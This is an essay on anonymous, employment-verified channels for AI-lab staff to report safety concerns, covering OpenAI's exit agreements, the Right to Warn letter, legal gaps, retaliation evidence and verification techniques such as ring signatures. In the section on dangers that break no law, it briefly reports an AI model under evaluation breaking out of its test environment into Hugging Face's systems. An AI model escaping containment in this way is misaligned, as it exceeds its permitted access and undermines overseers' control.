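# Anonymous Verified-Employee Channels for Raising Safety Concerns at AI Labs

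## What these channels are and why AI labs need them

An anonymous verified-employee channel lets an employee raise a concern without revealing their name to its readers, while someone confirms that they work at the company. The idea combines two older practices. Companies and regulators run tip lines that accept unsigned reports, and journalists verify their sources' identities but keep them confidential. Interest in such channels for AI companies grew in 2024, after a dispute at OpenAI over contracts that made departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise the company.

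The dispute mattered because staff at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, learn things that nobody outside can. A researcher may watch a model fail a safety test, or notice that a team skipped a check to meet a launch date. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in a letter to the company's safety overseers that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Governments could learn of the same risks by other means, such as outside audits or incident reports, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) noted that the United States required almost none of these. Some dangers also arise before there is any product to inspect, because labs use their models internally first.

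Two news stories from the autumn of 2026 suggest how much the public may not see. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating incidents on that scale. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed people who knew of debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the newest internal models could be safe to release. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Readers cannot tell how many of these people work at either lab, or what any of them saw first-hand. A verified channel would at least confirm where they work.

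Some insiders do speak openly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two months earlier, about a thousand AI workers had signed a letter to the US government, according to Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026). But Coxon's warning, as Fortune reported it, was about the race between the labs, not any particular test. Disclosing a test score or an incident log is riskier, because confidentiality agreements cover them and because frontier labs pay staff partly in equity (shares, or units that behave like shares), which employees could lose.

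### Who knows the name

Suppose a researcher runs a routine safety evaluation and finds that a new model can be coaxed past its safeguards into planning and carrying out crippling cyberattacks. Managers add protections that the researcher thinks anyone could bypass. The summary for the people deciding on the release leaves out the result.

The researcher could make an anonymous report, so that the recipient does not know who made it. For example, the researcher might fill in a web form from a home computer and never open it again. The recipient then has no name to reveal, but cannot ask which version of the model failed or rule out a prankster or a competitor. The content may also identify the researcher. If only four people saw the test result, then the anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the report judging by what it reveals, has four members.

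With a confidential report, the recipient knows who is speaking and promises not to tell others. Our researcher might call a board member, give their name and answer questions for an hour. This is much better for getting at the facts, but the researcher now depends on the board member's discretion and ability to keep the promise under pressure from colleagues or a court.

Pseudonymous reporting lies in between. The recipient does not learn the researcher's name, but the researcher keeps a fixed label, such as a case number with a password, and can log back in later to read follow-up questions. OpenAI's internal reporting service, the Integrity Line, works this way. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) commits to sending follow-up questions through the line and states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. The company calls this anonymous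 reporting, which is accurate, since a pseudonymous report is an anonymous one that the recipient can reply to.

None of this establishes that the researcher works at the lab. A verified-employee channel checks employment without publishing the employee's name. The person who does the checking may know the name and keep it confidential, while the report is anonymous to everyone else. People often fail to distinguish confidentiality from anonymity. When insiders complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in 2024, a letter on their behalf described them as "anonymous and confidential", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The phrase doesn't make clear who, if anyone, knew their names.

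### The kinds of channel

The researcher has roughly six places to go. Individual services differ, so the table gives the usual arrangement.

| Channel | Who knows the name | Who checks employment | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified forum (a message board for staff) | The operator, if it keeps sign-up records | The operator, often through a work email address | Other members, and anyone to whom they pass it on |
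| Verified open letter | The organisers, unless their method hides it from them | The organisers | The public |
| Ethics hotline (a phone line or web form that a company or its contractor runs) | Nobody, or the company's compliance staff if the reporter chooses | Often nobody, if the report is anonymous | Compliance or legal staff, who may pass it to the board |
| Regulator's portal | Nobody, or agency staff | The agency, if it follows up | The agency |
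| Non-profit intermediary | Its staff, if the reporter tells them | Its staff, if anyone | Whomever the reporter agrees to approach |
| Journalist | The reporter, and perhaps an editor | The reporter | The public, and the company along with it |

The hotline is useful because its reports go to people who work alongside those who can stop a release, but the employer runs it, which creates a conflict of interest. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Under the January 2026 policy, the compliance team manages the hotline. A regulator doesn't have this conflict, and the European Union opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025. But a regulator may have no power over the researcher's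 concern.

The same journalist observed that sources almost always come to the press last, after raising the matter informally and then trying an official route that failed. This is useful but limited evidence, because people satisfied with the official route have no reason to contact a reporter. Evidence from staff in general would be better. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust the policy that covers them.

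### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then reporting for Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees had already earned this equity, so the company was threatening to take back past pay, often worth millions of dollars. Bullock and Arnold point out that the ban covered even criticism based entirely on public facts, a restriction that protecting trade secrets could not explain.

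How OpenAI presented the documents added to the pressure. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's follow-up story, which reports that in two cases the documents expired after seven days, hardly long enough to find a lawyer. One former employee declined the first version and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that it could prevent him from selling it. Units in a private company can't be traded on an open market, so blocking their sale comes close to cancelling them. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the practice went back to at least 2017 and made signers personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

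Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and claimed not to have known about the provision. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on the second claim. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Fortune (2025) reported that, a year later, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about the provision. Whether Altman knew remains in dispute, since Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and executives sometimes sign documents without reading them.

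Altman's first statement is more instructive about channels. If it is true, OpenAI kept most of its former staff quiet for years without ever carrying out the threat. Piper found that most of them gave in and signed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

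OpenAI retreated within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported a message of 23 May telling former staff that the company would not cancel any vested units. It also released them from the promise not to criticise, except where that promise had been mutual. The complaint to the SEC that summer raised a further concern, that OpenAI's agreements seemed to make staff ask permission before they went to a regulator. OpenAI denied this. Grassley (2024), a US senator who has long campaigned against such agreements, wrote to Altman to ask how many requests for such permission the company had received since 2023.

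In Bullock and Arnold's view, a promise from one company changed very little in law, since any other lab could still write the same contract. In the statement that accompanied its policy, OpenAI (2026) also confirmed that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The researcher with the missing test result would have to work out whether this rule forbids disclosing it.

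### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies have a lot of information about the risks of their systems, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so.

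The letter's signatures show the signers' fear more clearly than its text does. Seven people signed by name and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer employed at a frontier lab at the time. The letter doesn't explain how anyone confirmed that the anonymous signers worked where they claimed, so readers had to rely on the seven named signers, whose reputations were at stake.

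Hilton and colleagues wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to allow open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for staff to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that staff should be able to check that the process hides their identity. A good channel probably needs to offer this and also to confirm that the people using it are staff, which is a separate requirement.

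In return, the signers accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should try it before going public. Until then, they held that staff should stay free to speak to the public, and that companies should not dismiss, demote, take equity from or otherwise retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

OpenAI replied, in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. The hotline, called the Integrity Line, had opened that April. But its reports go to the company's own compliance staff, and the signers had asked for much more. Under the 2026 policy, compliance staff decide with in-house experts whether to escalate a safety concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. Employees may go to government bodies without telling the company. The policy provides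 no route to an independent expert organisation.

The letter also drew fair criticism for containing almost no facts. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found just one specific complaint in the press coverage, Kokotajlo's remark that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The article allowed that the agreements might have kept the signers from saying more, but they may also have had little more to say. An outsider could not tell which, and that seems a better argument for a working channel than anything in the letter.

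### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower law often does not protect employees who raise safety concerns about legal conduct. It shields protected disclosures, which are reports that qualify because of their subject, their recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that California's general whistleblower statute, the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff, covered only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe much the same gap across the country. There is no single federal whistleblower law, protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

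It is unclear whether the lab in the example has broken any law. Bullock and Arnold, who discuss a very similar hypothetical, think a resourceful prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, especially if the company had also misdescribed its tests in public. That is little comfort to an employee deciding whether to speak up beforehand. Sayidali and colleagues give a case closer to real events. In 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency.

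Bullock and Arnold accept that the law is narrow for good reason. Companies have real secrets, and a rule that protected any report of any worry would let a disgruntled employee hand technical details to a competitor. But they point out that a middle standard already exists. US federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger whether or not anybody has broken a law, and railroad workers have a similar right to report hazardous conditions. Legislators, including California's, have started to write rules of this kind for AI. Even a well-drafted rule, though, mostly helps after the employer has retaliated. Anonymity can prevent retaliation in the first place, whether or not the danger is illegal, but only while the employee's identity stays hidden.

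### From a concern to a decision

A concern helps only if someone raises it, is believed, reaches a person with the power to act, and survives the consequences. In the researcher's case, that person must be able to delay the release or order a retest. If each of these four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, about one concern in sixteen would meet them all.

The conditions for a successful warning depend on one another and often conflict. Giving a model's version number and exact test score would help a researcher convince a board member, but it would also narrow the possible sources to the handful of people who saw those details. A journalist may fully believe the researcher but be unable to stop the release. A warning can stop a dangerous release and still end the career of the person who gave it. Colleagues will see what happened to that person, and those with test results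 of their own may be less willing to report them.

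## Retaliation and the decision to stay silent

Most of an employee's choice between speaking and staying quiet fits into one inequality. The employee speaks when

p × B > q × C

Here p is the chance that someone with the power to act does act on the report, and q is the chance that the company identifies the employee. C is what the employee can expect to lose if identified. B is the value of the good that would follow from action on the report, measured in the same unit as C, as the largest sum of money the employee would personally give up to bring that good about. Anyone who risks a job over a safety test has made some judgement of this kind, though few people would put it that way.

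### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher whose failed safety test never reached the people deciding on a release has a $2 million equity grant that vests, or becomes theirs in instalments, over four years, and two years have passed. Dismissal would forfeit the remaining $1 million, and the researcher might lose another $200,000 in pay before finding a new job. If the chance of dismissal is one in four once the company knows the researcher's name, C is a quarter of $1.2 million, or $300,000. B is $1 million, the amount the researcher would give up to get the release delayed.

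| Report | p | q | p × B | q × C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 20% | 100% | $200,000 | $300,000 | Stay silent |
| Anonymous | 10% | 25% | $100,000 | $75,000 | Speak |
| Anonymous and rarely believed | 5% | 25% | $50,000 | $75,000 | Stay silent |

If the researcher signs the report, the company knows who wrote it, and the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. Anonymity reduces the expected loss because four people saw the test result, and a manager who picks one of them at random has a 25% chance of being right. But an unsigned report is also less persuasive. If that halves the chance of action, reporting is still worthwhile by a small margin. If it reduces the chance to a quarter of what it was, the expected loss again exceeds the expected gain.

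The reason is clearer if the inequality is rearranged so that the researcher speaks when p/q is greater than C/B, which is 0.3 here. Anonymity changes only p/q, and it helps only if it cuts the chance of identification (q) by a larger factor than the chance of action (p). Proof of employment is meant to raise p again without raising q. If it got p back to 20%, p/q would be 0.8, and the researcher would speak even with twice as much to lose.

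Anonymity doesn't change C, since a researcher whom the company unmasks stands to lose just as much as one who signed, but vesting does. Two years later, with the whole grant vested, dismissal would cost only the $200,000 in pay, and C would fall to $50,000, low enough for the researcher to sign. (This assumes that the company can't take away vested shares, which OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreements until 2024.) In practice, many technology companies top up their grants every year or so, so most staff always have some unvested shares.

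The inequality also leaves out the harm to other people. A manager guessing among four suspects will probably guess wrong and retaliate against a colleague who didn't make the report.

Leaving a lab can be expensive even if nobody retaliates. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned with a public warning in September, gave up his equity to leave the company. Anonymity does not protect against that kind of loss.

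### What happened to people who spoke

Employees don't know p, q or C, so they have to guess, mostly from what they have seen happen to others. The best-known figures come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where a named employee brought the fraud to light, that employee lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

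That is a very high rate, but it comes from a small and unusual group. Employees exposed only a minority of the frauds, and those who did all worked for companies accused of serious fraud, whose managers had more to hide than most and were perhaps more willing to hide it. The researcher in the example, however, works for a company that may have broken no law.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers more than fraud. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The upper figure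 counts every case with unclear evidence as retaliation, and the lower figure counts none of them.

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27 to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30%). Four people received death threats. Speaking up hurt the careers of 43 to 57%, but 17 to 30% did better afterwards and the rest saw little change. Beri and Baker also cite an earlier study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, in which half the participants described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

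I would not read 57 to 67% as the odds that the next person who speaks will face retaliation. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased towards famous cases and cases where the report eventually worked. It's hard to say whether this makes the retaliation figure too high or too low. Journalists like a story about a persecuted employee, which would make it too high, but the sample also leaves out anyone whose employer silenced them before the public heard of the matter, which would make it too low.

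The bias matters even more for anonymity. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to the sampling, since an unnamed source rarely becomes famous, and to stress, which they think clouded people's decisions. Two of the four later lost their anonymity. They were Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had leaked US government secrets to WikiLeaks and The Intercept respectively. A government hunting for a leaker has criminal investigators and search warrants, so their exposure is poor evidence of what would happen to someone who used a company hotline.

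There is also a respectable argument for giving one's name. Beri and Baker point out that a public whistleblower may be safer in one respect, because everyone can see if the employer retaliates. In the model, going public raises q to 100% but may lower C. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement fits this quite well, since the company backed down after the press reported the story. But this protection depends on a journalist's interest, and most safety concerns are too technical or too small to attract it.

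Fear of retaliation deterred at least 43% of these 30 people, doubt that anyone would act on the report deterred at least 40%, and social pressure, such as a workplace culture hostile to whistleblowing, deterred at least 47%. Because the evidence was thin, the true shares could be much higher. Anonymity helps with fear of retaliation and perhaps with social pressure. It doesn't help someone who expects the company to ignore the report, and if it makes the report less credible, it gives them another reason to stay silent. All 30 eventually spoke, so people who were too frightened or discouraged ever to do so might rank these deterrents differently.

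None of this shows that more people would speak up if retaliation hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested that more directly in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*. US states set their own levels of unemployment benefit and raise them at different times. A more generous benefit makes losing a job less painful but doesn't make any particular workplace more dangerous. If workers complain more after a rise, a likely reason is that being fired would hurt them less. They found that complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator did increase after benefits rose.

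This is better causal evidence than any collection of case studies, and it supports the right-hand side of the inequality. It is less clear how far it applies to AI labs. A few hundred dollars a week matters a lot to a warehouse worker and very little to someone with $1 million in unvested shares, so a lab or a legislature would have to change C by far more to have a similar effect.

Beri and Baker expect retaliation to hurt AI staff more than most people, because their careers are so lucrative and the industry is small enough for gossip to follow them. They seem right about lost equity, but I'm less sure about lost careers, since labs compete fiercely for researchers and someone fired by one may well find work at another. That person has less to fear from unemployment than from losing their shares, or becoming known across the industry as someone who can't be trusted with secrets.

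### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed four people who worked on safety, in two episodes. In both, the company and the people it dismissed disagree about the reason.

In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger whistleblower laws, see the case as part of a pattern in which staff cannot speak freely. The timing fits retaliation, but it would look the same if a genuine complaint had happened to arrive in those weeks. To tell the difference, an outsider would want to know when the complaint was made and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints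 against people who had raised no concerns, but employers seldom publish either.

Sayidali and colleagues also argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation serves as a warning to everyone still at the company. This holds even if OpenAI's account is true, because colleagues can't check the reason any better than the public can, and a cautious one will raise their estimate of C.

More is known about the second episode. Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three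 had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later the researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety overseers. The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not give any more detail about what the three had done. Their own accounts describe three rather different situations:

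- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reported his claim that OpenAI had stopped trusting him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
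- Wang's account concerns an email. She had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the three also denied a rumour that they had leaked information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the resulting article had damaged their own work.

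Both sides could be telling the truth. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR and still have found that he shared something he shouldn't have. The letter says the company was writing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, which would leave plenty of room for honest disagreement about the limits. But if the rules were that unsettled, dismissal seems a harsh response to a first mistake. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by saying which rule each person broke, and could probably do so without revealing the information itself.

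Koch, writing with two co-authors who also support whistleblowers, pointed to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September Sam Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two weeks later OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that. In Koch's view, OpenAI punished people for doing what it had just promised to do. I think this goes a bit too far, because a promise to give evaluators access doesn't entitle each employee to decide what evaluators get.

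Companies have reasons to control these conversations. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that outside reviewers may learn about a lab's security weaknesses or its unreleased work. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But they also note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Reviewers can therefore serve as a reporting channel, though not an anonymous one. If staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably say less, and reviewers will miss the problems that only staff know about.

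None of the three had used an anonymous channel, so their case can't show whether such channels protect people. One could hardly have helped Korbak, whose job was to deal with METR under his own name. But the case does affect the consequences other staff expect if they raise concerns, and it wasn't the first of its kind. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, one on a safety team and the other with past experience on it. Almost anything useful that a safety researcher could tell an outsider is confidential, so an employer can nearly always cite mishandling information as the reason for a dismissal, whether or not it is the real one.

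The letter describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is plausible, but the three had already left and had an obvious interest in how people saw their dismissal. They also mentioned a petition on slowing frontier AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. A company can't easily dismiss 394 people, so signing a general statement with them is far safer than telling an evaluator about a specific failed test. Staff who were comfortable signing the petition could still avoid reporting a failed test.

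The researchers asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed. The letter puts some pressure on the company but isn't binding. Of these requests, clear rules for talking to evaluators would be the easiest to grant, and they would help OpenAI defend any future dismissal.

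### Asking staff about silence

Silence isn't visible the way dismissals are, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask workers. The figure that got the most attention in 2026 came from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers the agency surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

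These reasons closely match the C in the model. The 82% figure is much less informative than it looks, though. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it counted both a person who let an exaggerated sales claim pass and one who hid a dangerous test result. It also counted anyone who had ever kept quiet in a meeting, even if they emailed their manager about the concern an hour later. Most people in most jobs have probably kept quiet at least once, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell whether AI workers do it more.

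It is also unclear who answered the survey. "AI workers" could mean researchers at frontier labs or people who add a chatbot to accounting software. If respondents only had to tick a box about their job, some may not work in AI at all. A marketing agency also benefits from a striking headline. I consider the survey weak evidence that fear of retaliation is common in the wider industry, and almost no evidence about how common it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

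The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) opened a survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks them what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know of. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. AIWI has promised a report on the findings and says it won't rank the companies, which removes one motive for staff to make their own employer look good.

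To check that anonymous respondents work at a lab, AIWI relies partly on how it recruits them. It also asks small questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes responses that contradict themselves. These checks should catch pranksters, but they would be less good at catching someone who recently left the lab or an outsider with friends there. AIWI also promises respondents "no metadata collection", which seems to conflict with its statement that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two may be compatible if AIWI monitors only things like completion times, but the apparent conflict might deter nervous employees from responding.

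Even with perfect verification of employment, who chooses to respond could still skew the results. People with a grievance have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about whistleblowing, which would make silence look more common than it is. The most frightened employees may not open the link, which would make silence look less common.

An old survey technique might persuade some frightened employees to respond. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether any single "yes" was forced by the coin. About half the answers will be forced, so if 70% of people say yes, the true share is about 40% (because 50% + half of 40% = 70%). This makes the estimate noisier, which matters when only a few hundred people at a lab work on safety. The method also hides only the truthful answer, so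 the survey still needs some way to establish that each respondent works at the lab.

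## Proving employment without revealing a name

Every way of proving employment relies on something the employer issued, such as an email account, a badge or a login. In most channels now in use, someone sees the name attached to it and promises not to keep a record of it. Cryptographers have designed methods that don't reveal the name to anyone, but few employees can use them yet.

### A code sent to a work inbox

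The forum Blind uses the simplest check. It sends a code to a new user's work email address, and the user enters the code to show that they can open the inbox. Blind then disconnects the address from the account and creates a username, according to WorkLife (2022). It can't recover a password afterwards, so a user who forgets theirs has to sign up again.

Blind promises not to store users' email addresses, according to its app-store description, reproduced in unitQ's *Blind*. Users have to take this on trust. Guo and Chung (2023) point out in *Nozee* that Blind's server still receives the address at sign-up, and that the address may contain the user's name.

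The employer is probably the bigger worry, because it runs the inbox and can see the code arrive. A message from Blind reveals little, since many people join to compare salaries, but one from a whistleblowing service would reveal far more. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, rejected emailed codes for this reason when a Harvard lab built verification tools for Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers. Companies can also block the emails, which prompted the prototype that ETHGlobal's *zkblind* describes. Former employees can't open their old work inbox.

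### Badges and offer letters

A human reviewer can check employment instead. The employee sends a photo of a staff badge, offer letter or payslip, and the reviewer decides whether it looks real. Nothing has to pass through the employer's systems, and former staff can take part. But the reviewer learns the employee's name and often other details, such as the job title and salary usually given in an offer letter. The employee can black out those details, but if they also black out the name, the reviewer can't tell whose document it is.

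Badge photos are also easy to forge, because few outsiders know what a particular lab's badge looks like and anyone can edit an image. A careful reviewer might ask for a second document or a short video call, but that means collecting more information about someone who wants to stay anonymous.

### How "We Will Not Be Divided" checked its signers

"We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from February 2026, used both methods. Its signers, from Google and OpenAI, urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US military use AI models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half were anonymous.

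Signers proved their employment by work email or with a document, and a single reviewer checked the evidence. The organisers, who worked for neither company, promised to delete the details of anonymous signers within 24 hours. An anonymous signer therefore had to trust one person for about a day, which is not much to ask, but nobody checked the reviewer's work. Engadget described everyone on the list as a current employee, but verified signers could also be former employees.

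To their credit, the organisers logged their known errors, which were one false signature and two people who signed twice. That is less than 1% of 450 signatures. But the log includes only errors that somebody noticed, and deletion makes double signing very hard to notice.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer signs anonymously using a work email address, and the reviewer approves the signature and deletes the address. If the engineer signs again a few days later with a photo of a badge, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with and counts the same person twice. If the engineer had signed by name, the reviewer could have checked the list for a duplicate. The two double signers in the log are therefore a minimum, and a later audit can't produce a more accurate count because the evidence has been deleted.

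Storing a scrambled version of each email address, known as a hash, would let organisers recognise returning signers, but it would not keep signers anonymous if their employer got hold of the list. Hashes can't be reversed, but the same address always produces the same hash, so the employer could hash every address in its staff directory and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this only until the employer got the key as well. Anyone who seizes all the files that organisers use to recognise returning signers can also use them to test whether a particular employee signed.

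Signing twice hardly matters for a petition. If 20 people had signed twice among roughly 225 anonymous signatures, there would still be 205 separate signers. It matters much more for a report of a failed safety test, where a second witness may decide whether anyone listens. The system that Trapp describes keeps each report sealed until another employee reports the same kind of problem at the same company, so anyone who could pass as two employees could unseal their own report.

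### Proof from everyday records

Trapp describes three other checks, all of which try to leave nothing suspicious for the employer to find.

One tool uses the office network. Large companies own known blocks of internet addresses, so a website can tell when someone connects from inside. The tool disguises the connection as traffic to a popular site, then issues a signed token recording that an unnamed person was recently on the company's network. This doesn't work for small companies, which have no such block, and office guests may be able to pass the test. The disguise also fails on a work laptop if the employer decrypts web traffic.

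Another method uses sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, which have often already confirmed a person's work email. A browser extension produces proof that the site shows a confirmed address at the company, and hides the rest. Former staff can use this if they confirmed the address before they left. Trapp presents the process as happening entirely on the employee's device, but the pseudonymous writer mempirate (2025) explains that a third party has to vouch for the record of what the site sent. The two ends of an ordinary web connection share the same key, so a user could otherwise rewrite that record.

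The last check uses the digital signature that mail servers attach to outgoing email, a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The tool generates a random grocery list. The employee emails it from their work address to a personal one, then uploads the email. Because the list is new, nobody can pass with an old email from a colleague. A grocery list attracts no attention by itself, although an employer that knew about the method could search its mail archive for similar lists. The zkblind prototype needs no new email because it can use the welcome message a company sends each new employee.

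### Signing as one of a group

An ordinary digital signature identifies the signer. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) described a ring signature, which shows only that the signer belongs to a particular group. In the paper's example, a cabinet member who wants to leak a story about the prime minister signs it using their own secret key and the other members' public keys. A journalist can confirm that someone in the cabinet signed the story, but has no better than a 1 in r chance of guessing who, where r is the number of people in the ring.

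A toy version with three people shows how this is possible. Each person has a rule that turns one digit into another. Anyone can apply the rule forwards, but only its owner can work backwards. The message sets a target, say 7. A valid signature is three digits, one for each rule, that the rules turn into digits whose sum ends in 7.

Bob, the signer, picks random digits for Alice and Carol, and their rules turn these into 4 and 8. The three results must add up to 17, so Bob's own rule must produce a 5, and he works backwards to find the digit that gives it. A reader runs all three digits forwards through the rules and checks that the results add up to 17. Alice or Carol could have produced exactly the same signature, so it doesn't reveal that Bob signed. The real scheme uses enormous numbers and a more complicated way of combining them, because Rivest and colleagues found that someone could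 forge a signature under plain addition without any secret key.

Even if someone later broke every key in the ring, they could forge new signatures but couldn't identify who made an old one. The content of the message can still identify the signer, though. *A Quick Intro to Ring Signatures* points out that a cabinet member who had often complained about the prime minister would be the top suspect anyway. Similarly, if our researcher reports a test result that only four people saw, suspicion would fall on those four, even if the ring included 2,000 colleagues.

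Nobody else in the ring has to agree or even know about it, so the method can be used when the employer objects. But it is rather unfair on colleagues, who come under suspicion for a message they have never seen.

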